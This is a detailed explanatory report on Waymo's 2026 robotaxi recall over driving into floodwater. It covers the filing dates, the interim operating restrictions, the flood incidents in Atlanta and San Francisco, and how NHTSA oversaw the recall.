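Supporters also point to safety. In 2017 they told legislators that driverless cars had already proved safer than human drivers, and the evidence has grown a great deal since then. Waymo reports a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles. The San Antonio Current, in an otherwise critical article, accepted that systems like Waymo's tend to have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. If so, rules that slow the cars' spread could lead to more deaths.

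*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg CityLab essay, treats the comparison as unsettled and argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis do prove safer. Waymo's record is also not evidence of its competitors' safety. The San Antonio Current cited an analysis by the news site Electrek that put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at nine times that of the average human driver. Waymo and Tesla can apply for a Texas authorization with the same self-certified form, which does not require their crash history.

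For floods in particular, the crash record is almost no help. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that about 100 people die in US floods each year, that half of them die in vehicles, and that Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That makes one vehicle flood death for every 64 billion miles. Over 127 million miles of average driving, the expected number of such deaths would be

127 million / 64 billion ≈ 0.002

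Even if Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in floods, the expected number of flood deaths over 127 million miles would be only 0.2, and the most likely number would still be zero. The exact figure depends on how often the cars drive in flood-prone places and whether anyone is inside, but no plausible adjustment would make 127 million miles enough to test their safety in floods. An excellent overall record therefore does not rule out a serious weakness in a rare situation like this one.

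Human drivers have that weakness too, as San Antonio's rescue figures show. *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*, a post on the Texas blog Off the Kuff about the service's expected return in May, acknowledged this but noted that people at least have an incentive to stay out of the water. Waymo has an incentive as well, since it loses an expensive car and some of its reputation, but its software can't feel fear, so any caution has to come from the company's engineers or from someone with the power to require it.

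A software fault can also be present in every Waymo in the country, whereas one driver's bad judgement affects one car. A correction can reach every Waymo too. San Antonio could at most have protected its own streets, and even a state order would have left the cars in Phoenix and Atlanta unchanged. Only the federal government could require a remedy for the whole fleet.

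## The federal recall

Waymo declared the defect itself, so NHTSA did not have to order a remedy. A recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration that its product has a safety defect, and it legally requires the manufacturer to correct the defect. The cars can stay on the road in the meantime, and Waymo was still carrying passengers in Atlanta later in May.

NHTSA gave the flood recall the number 26E026, in which the "E" stands for equipment. The recalled product is the driving system rather than the Jaguar it was installed in, so Waymo, not the carmaker, was responsible for reporting and correcting the fault.

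### From the flood to the public notice

On 20 April, the day floodwater swept the robotaxi away, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. Its internal Safety Board reviewed the case on Friday 24 April and decided on a recall. Federal rules then gave the company five working days, until Friday 1 May, to report the defect to NHTSA.

Sources give three different dates for that report. Waymo gave 30 April, according to ABC13 Houston, and Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* has the same date. NHTSA dated the report 1 May in its letter acknowledging the recall. The copy NHTSA published is dated 6 May, which would have made the report three working days late.

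The first two dates could both be correct if Waymo sent the report on Thursday evening from California, which is three hours behind Washington, and NHTSA logged it on Friday.

The date of 6 May probably belongs to a later step, such as a resubmission. Waymo's next recall, 26E035, which concerned freeway construction zones, has the same five-day gap. NHTSA's letter about that recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates Waymo's report to 12 June, but the earliest copy NHTSA published is dated 17 June. The text of that copy is probably older than its printed date, because Waymo wrote in it that it "will apply the remedy" and later told the agency that it had started doing so on 16 June. If the flood report went through the same process, Waymo met its deadline. NHTSA did not complain of lateness in its letter.

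NHTSA sent that letter on 11 May and announced the recall the next day, according to Reuters' *Waymo to recall nearly 3,800 robotaxis over self-driving software issue* (2026). The public learned of the defect 18 days after Waymo decided there was one.

Some coverage confused the order of events. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* says that Waymo initiated the recall on 24 April, which is the date of the decision, not of the report. CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) says that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles in response to the Atlanta flood in May. Waymo had already decided on the recall before that flood, and the recall did not take the cars out of service.

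### What Waymo recalled

The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation Waymo driving systems, produced from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. All are on vehicles that can drive with no human inside. Waymo left out systems on vehicles that need a person inside, presumably because a person at the wheel could brake for the water.

Waymo continued producing vehicles after 20 April, but the recall covers only the system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A system built the next day with identical driving software falls outside the recall because it was under the new restrictions from the start. By November the driverless fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, so at least 697 of them are not among the 3,791 recalled. Waymo told NHTSA that newly produced vehicles use its latest operating scope,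 which suggests that the restrictions apply to them too.

Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled systems had the defect. Estimates for software defects are often 100 per cent because copies of the same software have the same faults. In a recall of brake hoses, by comparison, a manufacturer might expect to find a fault in 2 per cent of them because one batch was bad. Waymo's estimate does not measure how often the defect led a car into water. That could happen only if a car met a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, and even then the car might have stopped.

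Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car met an impassable flood on a fast road once every 50 years and drove into the water half the time. All the cars would have the defect, but any one of them would have a 1 per cent chance of entering a flood in a given year. Across 3,791 cars, that would be about 38 entries a year.

The real frequency is unknown. In its chronology for NHTSA, Waymo listed only the loss in San Antonio. It did not mention the car stranded at McCullough Avenue two weeks earlier or the cars caught in Phoenix in 2025. Manufacturers have to list the principal events behind a recall decision, so Waymo apparently did not count these among them. The streets may have been too slow to count as a "higher-speed roadway", or the cars may have got stuck for another reason. Outsiders can't check the first possibility because Waymo did not define the term. The only speed limit in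 the report is 40 mph, for the road in San Antonio.

### The restrictions of 20 April

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating scope of its cars. The company told NHTSA that it did this through "weather-related operational controls" and changes to the cars' maps. It had applied both to every affected vehicle by the end of 20 April.

Waymo did not explain either measure further. Weather controls probably mean that staff or software keep cars off certain roads, or off all roads, when heavy rain is likely. A map change can mark a stretch of road as closed to the cars so the route planner avoids it. According to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, Waymo said the constraints limited access to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur. Waymo has not published a list of those roads or the amount of rain that triggers the controls.

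Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, wrote that Waymo had removed many of the roads most likely to flood from its operating areas. That is a plausible reading of "changes to the maps", but Waymo's report does not include the number of roads, and some may be closed to the cars only in bad weather.

Waymo reported no change in how a car responds once it meets water. A car that reached a flooded 40 mph road in spite of the restrictions could still have slowed down and driven in. The expected number of cars entering floods is

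entries = encounters with floods × chance of driving in

and the interim remedy reduces only the number of encounters. In the invented example, the fleet has about 76 encounters a year and a one-in-two chance of driving in. Restrictions that prevented nine encounters in ten would cut the entries from 38 to about 4. If Waymo also changed the software so that the cars drove into only one flood in ten, there would be fewer than one entry a year.

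Such restrictions fail when a flood forms on a road nobody has marked, or before anyone has recognised the danger from the weather. Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta in May began before any official alert.

The interim measures that Waymo described change where and when its cars go. Fox Business called them a "software update", and NHTSA called them an "interim update" in its letter. These phrases are not exactly wrong, since the cars receive new map data electronically, but either could lead readers to think Waymo had corrected how its cars drive.

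### Whether Waymo has filed a final remedy

In the report dated 6 May, Waymo wrote that it was "developing the final remedy". It left the boxes for the type of remedy and the cause of the defect blank. NHTSA replied that Waymo must describe the remedy in an amended report, but it did not ask about the cause or set a date for the amendment. Under Part 573 of the federal regulations, which governs these reports, a manufacturer supplies missing information as it becomes available.

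No amended report for 26E026 appears to be public as of early December 2026, more than seven months after Waymo decided on the recall. The 6 May version is the only one available, so there is no public evidence that Waymo has filed a final remedy. It may have filed one, however, since search engines can take months to pick up new NHTSA documents.

Press reports do not make clear whether Waymo has completed the final remedy. CultureMap reported in September that Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better, but did not identify the update as the final remedy. On 10 November Hawkins wrote that Waymo was still working on a fix, but he may have been relying on the documents from May.

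In its letter, NHTSA told Waymo to submit eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, each counting the units remedied. The first is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which the company notifies purchasers, but Waymo owns all the cars and has no purchasers to notify, so it isn't clear which quarter counts as the first. If it was the quarter that included May, the first two reports were due by 30 July and 30 October. Neither seems to be public. An undated third-party copy of the NHTSA database entry shows a completion rate of 0 per cent, but that may be the figure shown before any report arrives.

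### The construction-zone recall

Waymo gave a fuller account in recall 26E035. That recall began with cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the two recalls, using the documents NHTSA published.

| | Floods (26E026) | Construction zones (26E035) |
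|---|---|---|
| Systems recalled | 3,791, fifth and sixth generation | 3,871, fifth generation |
| Incidents Waymo described | 1 | 13 |
| Safety Board's decision | 24 April | 8 June |
| Report date in NHTSA's letter | 1 May | 12 June |
| Date on earliest public report | 6 May | 17 June |
| Final remedy on all driverless cars | No public report | 29 June |
| Amended report describing it | None public | 2 July |

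At first, Waymo also described this remedy only briefly. It promised software improvements and new operational protocols, and committed to updating the report once it had deployed them. NHTSA did not demand an amendment in its letter this time, probably because Waymo had at least outlined the remedy.

Waymo kept its promise within weeks. In the amended report that NHTSA published, it said the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also changed its operations so that remote assistance staff can do more if a car enters a zone. In a comparable report on flooding, Waymo would explain whether its cars now stop for water they may not be able to cross, and on which roads.

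The blank box for the cause in the flood documents is weak evidence that Waymo's engineers had not finished their analysis. Waymo left the same box blank in its amended report in July, when it understood the construction-zone fault well enough to have corrected it. It gave the reasons for that fault in its description of the defect, but its description of the flood defect contains none.

Waymo decided on the flood recall four days after losing one car, whereas it decided on the construction-zone recall 58 days after the first incident. At least on the public record, it was much slower with the final remedy for flooding than for construction zones, where it completed the update three weeks after deciding on the recall.

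Part of the reason may be that a flood fix is harder to test. Engineers can set out cones on a closed track any day, but deep, moving water on a fast road is rare and dangerous to reproduce. Waymo could also wait if it was confident in its restrictions. Keeping cars off certain roads in heavy rain means losing some rides, but taking them off freeways affected its service every day.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) did not report the return to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles until 30 July. The company may have started with test drives and added passengers later.

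The remedy did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes for long. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came days after another software update meant to reduce such incidents. California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company stopped freeway trips nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086. The new recall is broader, covering closed freeway lanes in general and both generations of the system, so some of the incidents may have had different causes. Even so, a detailed description of a final remedy does not guarantee that the remedy works. Rivers likened the new restriction to the one in the flood recall, because in both cases Waymo limited where its cars could go while it worked on the software.

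### What "voluntary" means

Several outlets, including ABC13 Houston and the Miami Herald, called the flood recall voluntary. That is accurate in the sense that NHTSA did not order it. The agency can order a recall, but only after it investigates and finds a defect, and most manufacturers act before then.

Calling the recall "voluntary" is misleading if it suggests that Waymo was free to do nothing. Once a manufacturer concludes that its product has a safety defect, federal law requires it to tell NHTSA and provide a free remedy, and it can face civil penalties if it doesn't. Waymo had some discretion in judging whether its cars' behaviour amounted to a safety defect, but once its Safety Board made that judgement on 24 April, the company had to report it. In its letter, NHTSA wrote that the recall "will be conducted pursuant to Federal law".

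The Next Web made the opposite error, writing that Waymo was recalling the cars after federal regulators had "identified a software flaw". Waymo says its own board reviewed the case and decided to recall the cars. NHTSA has published nothing to suggest that it found the flaw first.

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer must write to each owner, but this duty has little effect when one company owns the whole fleet. Waymo told NHTSA, correctly under the rules, that it did not need to notify any owners or dealers. Passengers are most at risk in a flooded robotaxi, but the rules don't entitle them to a notice, so they had to learn of the defect from NHTSA's announcement, the press or Waymo.

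### Whether NHTSA investigated the flood defect

There is no public sign that NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars and floodwater before the recall or in the seven months after it. Reuters's 12 May report on the recall mentioned an NHTSA investigation of Waymo, but that one concerned a different incident, which The Next Web identified as a Waymo hitting a child in January.

NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation to examine whether a defect may exist. Once Waymo had declared a defect, an evaluation would have added little, although investigators could have demanded the car's logs and video and asked why the car kept going.

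The agency can also open a recall query to examine whether a recall covered enough vehicles and whether its remedy works, as it did with Waymo's school-bus recall. Waymo had finished installing the software fix for that recall on 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's report. A year later the agency opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents appeared to have happened after the fix, according to Hawkins.

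NHTSA could open a similar query on flooding to test whether the 20 April restrictions were adequate, even without a final remedy to examine. It had not done so by early December, but this is only weak evidence that the agency was satisfied, since it took almost a year to question the school-bus fix.

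## Later floods and the return of service, May to November 2026

On Wednesday 20 May 2026, a month after Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta and caught several of them. Waymo paused service there and in three Texas cities for up to a week, while its San Antonio service stayed closed to riders until September. In November, robotaxis in San Francisco stopped at floodwater and blocked traffic.

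### The Atlanta flood

The rain fell during the evening rush hour. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported more than 2 inches, and AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) cited a radar estimate of over 4 inches in one spot northeast of downtown. Debris had clogged the storm drains. Just before 5:30 p.m., flooding shut the Downtown Connector, the stretch of interstate through the city centre. Traffic cameras showed human drivers driving into the water and getting stuck.

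Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one of its cars needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". The recovered car had nobody in it. It became stuck in the floodwaters, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", as quoted by Tolomia (2026) in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, which doesn't make clear that it was in the water. Both articles relied on the same spokesperson.

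Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights. An I-PACE is calculated to float in 0.46 metres of water, and SUV headlights are usually higher than that, so the car may have come close to floating. It probably stayed in place because the water was hardly moving or because enough had leaked into the car to hold it down.

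Accounts differ on how long the empty car was stuck. Waymo said it was there for about an hour before being recovered, while the local station 11Alive, cited by AccuWeather, reported that someone drove it away at about 9 a.m. on Thursday. Both could be true if a crew got the car out of the water that evening and left it parked overnight. The two accounts may also describe different cars.

Waymo did not name the Atlanta street or give its speed limit. It was probably an ordinary city street, because the company's freeway routes at the time were in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It is unknown whether the street counted as a "higher-speed roadway", the only kind of road the recall covers. The Dallas Express' *Waymo Suspends Dallas, Austin, Houston Robotaxis After Flood Incidents* says the recall also dealt with surface streets, but Waymo's filing does not support that. If the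 street was a slower one, the car made a mistake that the recall does not describe.

### A passenger's ride through the flood

Rachael Knudsen, the newspaper videographer whose Waymo entered a flooded road at normal speed, spent two and a half hours on a commute that usually takes 20 minutes. Her car got stuck three times.

The first time, the car tried to pull over for safety but pulled into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, it drove into a flooded road, jerked, and stopped for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own. The third time, near the Mechanicsville neighbourhood, water covered the road under a bridge. Knudsen said traffic in the left lane was moving fairly easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where there was more water, and an agent had to reverse it again.

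The app then estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. Knudsen spoke to a representative, and an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. Waymo said the robotaxi later continued without a tow.

Her account is the best public evidence of how a Waymo behaved in a flood after the restrictions took effect, because she saw the whole ride and was not involved in running the service. It suggests more than one fault. At Morehouse College, the car may not have detected the water at all. Under the bridge, other vehicles' progress showed which lane was shallower, but the software either failed to detect this or gave it too little weight. In the car park, the car entered the water during a manoeuvre meant to keep the passenger safe.

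During the ride, staff apparently reversed the car remotely, which goes beyond answering its queries. Someone watching the San Antonio car might therefore have been able to back it out if its tyres still had grip.

### When the alerts went out

The National Weather Service issued its flash flood warning for central Atlanta at 5:16 p.m. By then 1 to 1.5 inches of rain had fallen, and forecasters expected another 1 to 2 inches within half an hour. They wrote that flooding was under way or about to start. At 5:48 p.m. the service put the total at 2 to 3 inches and reported flooding along the interstate downtown.

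Waymo said the empty car got stuck before the agency had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other "operational triggers" took effect. It did not say what those triggers were or when the car entered the water, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. The claim is plausible, though, because the warning describes a storm that was already well advanced.

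The explanation fits Knudsen's ride less well. To finish the two-and-a-half-hour ride before the 5:16 p.m. warning, she would have had to set off by about 2:45, well before the rush-hour downpour, so her car was probably still driving after the warning. Waymo could not simply have sent it to a depot with a passenger aboard, but it could still have changed the route.

A restriction that depends on an alert works only if the alert leaves enough time to act:

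time to spare = time the road floods − time of the alert − time needed to clear the cars

In Atlanta, the interstate flooded about 14 minutes after the warning. If it takes 30 minutes to get every car off the affected streets, a street that flooded at the same time as the interstate would have flooded about 16 minutes before the work was finished. Even a strictly applied rule based on alerts would therefore have been too late for some streets there. In San Antonio in April, the first warning came about six hours before the likely time of the loss, so such a rule could have saved the car.

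Permanently closing flood-prone roads to the cars avoids this problem, but only on roads Waymo has already identified. The cars themselves can also provide warning of flooding. When Knudsen's robotaxi first got stuck, Waymo had direct evidence of flooding in that part of the city, but the same car still drove into water 15 minutes later.

Waymo had refined its extreme weather operations after San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, a republished Bloomberg report. After Atlanta, it promised to refine them again and to improve the cars' ability to detect and avoid flash floods. In a statement relayed by Tolomia, NHTSA said it had been in contact with Waymo about the case and was prepared to act if necessary. There is no public sign that the agency has acted.

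Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Bloomberg that pausing was right in the short term, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to function in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He thought Waymo would need more data on floods, which probably meant a lot of driving, some of it with people supervising or at the wheel. Such data is slow to collect because a given street may flood only a few times a year.

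### The pause in five cities

On 21 May, Waymo said it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. With San Antonio, where service had been suspended since April, that brought the total to five cities. Four days later Semafor reported six, but other coverage does not identify a sixth. Waymo may have halted service in another city during the stormy holiday weekend, or the figure may be a mistake.

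The three new Texas pauses were precautions. The Associated Press's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) quotes the company as acting "out of an abundance of caution for the forecasted severe weather". No Waymo was reported stuck in those three cities that week. By pausing on a forecast, the company loses rides when the storm misses, but it has time to get its cars off the streets.

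| City | Start of pause | Return of riders |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | By 21 May | 27 May |
| Austin | By 21 May | By late May, exact date not published |
| Dallas | By 21 May | By late May, exact date not published |
| Houston | By 21 May | By late May, exact date not published |
| San Antonio | By 21 April | Reported on 17 September |

The late-May dates come from a statement Waymo gave to CBS News Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, relying on that statement, reported that service had resumed in every city where Waymo had paused it. Taken literally, that would include San Antonio, but the same article says service there was still paused. Waymo probably meant only the cities where it had paused service the week before.

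Waymo's recall came before the Atlanta flood, and service continued elsewhere. The company had been serving 11 cities, and on 21 May it said that street service in Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Miami was unaffected. CultureMap (2026) mistakenly describes a nationwide withdrawal after Atlanta, followed by a gradual return over the summer that started with drier places such as Phoenix and Los Angeles.

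CultureMap may have confused the flood recall with a separate announcement. On the same day, Waymo suspended freeway trips in those four cities because of problems in construction zones. It resumed the trips in stages during the summer.

### San Antonio from May to October

Waymo was expected to return to San Antonio in the week after 10 May but did not, and it has not given a reason. The recall became public that week, which may have made it an awkward time to restart. The Atlanta flood on 20 May came too late to cause the original delay, but it may well have prolonged it.

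On 17 September, 149 days after the pause was first reported, Karlis (2026) reported in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* that riders could use the service again. In late April, just over a week into the pause, Government Technology had already called it Waymo's longest known stoppage.

Waymo probably gave no public rides in between. Bloomberg reported on 21 May that service in San Antonio was paused, and the Atlanta newspaper reported the same about a week later. In September, CultureMap wrote that the cars had been driving autonomously in the city for a few weeks but had not been available to customers. The evidence is thinnest for June, July and early August, when the service seems to have attracted little coverage. But a brief reopening and second closure would probably have made the local news, and both September articles describe a single long absence. Employees may have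 ridden in the cars during the final weeks of testing, as they had before the February launch.

When service returned, San Antonio had a few dozen cars, about as many as at the launch, when Waymo had talked about growing to hundreds. New customers had to download the app and join a waiting list.

On 14 October, Waymo opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, including trips to San Antonio International Airport. Waymo's announcement, *From the road* (2026), says the company had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in the three cities since opening there earlier in the year. It gives no separate figure for San Antonio, where the service had been closed for most of that time, and does not mention the flood or the pause. It presents Waymo as the newest way to catch a flight in the city, though the company had already offered airport trips before the flood.

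### The changes Waymo announced

According to CultureMap, before returning to San Antonio Waymo adjusted its alerts to respond quickly to changing weather such as heavy rain, updated its software to detect floodwater better, and changed how the cars adjust their navigation.

Faster alerts address the problem in Atlanta, where the water rose before the company reacted, but they would have made less difference in San Antonio, where official warnings had been in force for hours. Better detection could help a car like Knudsen's, which apparently entered water without slowing. It is less clear that it would have prevented the April loss, because Waymo had told NHTSA that the San Antonio car did detect the water. Improved detection might include a better estimate of depth, but no public description of the update includes this.

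The change to navigation is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that a car now turns around and takes another street when it finds water, which would correct the fault that led to the recall if the car also stops when it has no other route. It could equally mean that the route planner avoids certain roads when rain is forecast, much as the interim remedy already did. CultureMap also mentions an audit of potential flood zones. This would fit the map changes Waymo reported in April, but the claim needs better support because it appears in the same passage as the mistaken account of a nationwide withdrawal.

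Waymo has not published test results for any of these changes. The weeks of driving in San Antonio without customers could have tested the new alerts and routes, but could have tested the response to deep water only if the cars encountered it.

### San Francisco, 18 November

Early on Wednesday 18 November, a line of violent storms crossed the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast for hours and cut back its operations before the worst of the weather, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Neither the company nor the press said how many cars Waymo withdrew.

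At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street, beside the parkland strip called the Panhandle, and had flooded two lanes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the spouting water at the corner of Cole Street, blocking one of the few lanes still usable. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained to Waymo that the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Her description suggests that the car's wheels may have been in shallow water, but it had stopped short of the part it apparently treated as a hazard. Other Waymos had apparently stalled on the street.

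Around the same time, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. The car had pulled over about ten times at flooded streets. His video seems to show it stopped in front of water on Townsend Street. He could no longer reach the support line and guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, this was the weakness Koopman had identified after the city's power cut in December 2025.

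A third robotaxi was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. The entry does not make clear whether the car drove into water or broke down for another reason. Deep water is a plausible cause because firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater elsewhere on Bayshore Boulevard that morning, but "disabled" could also describe a car that had stopped and failed to continue.

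Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service, covering San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street. It told riders in the app that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear". Service was still suspended at 3 p.m., and Barmann reported that it would remain suspended for the rest of the day.

Some headlines did not distinguish cars in floodwater from cars stopped in front of it. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, wrote that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets, which could describe either case. The table separates the two as far as the reports allow.

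| Date | Place | Passenger aboard | Did the car enter the water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Atlanta, street not named | No | Yes, and got stuck |
| 20 May | Atlanta, church car park | Yes | Yes, while pulling over |
| 20 May | Atlanta, near Morehouse College | Yes | Yes, at normal speed |
| 20 May | Atlanta, near Mechanicsville | Yes | Yes, in the deeper lane |
| 18 November | San Francisco, Oak and Cole | Not reported | Stopped before the spouting water |
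| 18 November | San Francisco, apparently Townsend Street | Yes | Apparently stopped short |
| 18 November | San Francisco, Bayshore and Industrial | Not reported | Unclear |

The updated software may have made the cars more cautious, which would fit the pattern. Blocking a lane is much less dangerous than being swept away by floodwater. In one part of the Mission District, the water reportedly reached about three feet that day, roughly twice the depth at which an I-PACE is calculated to float.

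There are other explanations, however. The San Francisco cars reached the water in daylight, while the San Antonio car was swept away at night. Water shooting out of a manhole also rises above the road, so a car's sensors could detect it much as they detect any other obstacle. The Oak Street car may have stopped for the spout without assessing the flood. Waymo's spring filing had already implied that its cars were better at stopping on slower roads. A stop on a city street in November is therefore weak evidence that a car would now stop on a 40 mph road.

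### Checking whether a software remedy worked

NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus recall shows how the agency can examine whether a recall remedy worked. The school-bus defect resembles the flood defect because in both cases a car could slow correctly and then keep going. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA will examine the violations that occurred after Waymo finished the update, try to establish their cause and decide whether the remedy was adequate.

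This method depends on knowing when the remedy was complete. Waymo has not published that date for its flood remedy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars in San Francisco had the final remedy, an intermediate update or only the April restrictions.

Judging whether a remedy worked also requires enough incidents. School buses run every school day, and the Austin school district alone documented 19 violations, so a failed remedy becomes obvious fairly quickly. A Waymo might not reach a deep flood on a fast road for months, so a summer without incidents after a flood update would show very little about whether the update worked.

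### The pause before Thanksgiving

Waymo acted sooner when more storms were forecast. On Sunday 22 November, four days after the Oak Street flood, it announced that it would stop all Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. The company cited forecasts of severe atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain, and "historic King Tides", the highest tides of the year. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city appreciated Waymo's decision.

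King tides can flood coastal streets with little or no rain. Because their timing is predictable long in advance, they are among the easiest floods to avoid by pausing service, unlike the Atlanta downpour or a burst water main.

Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the pause would last indefinitely. Public reports up to 6 December do not appear to give the date riders returned or describe another Waymo caught in a flood.
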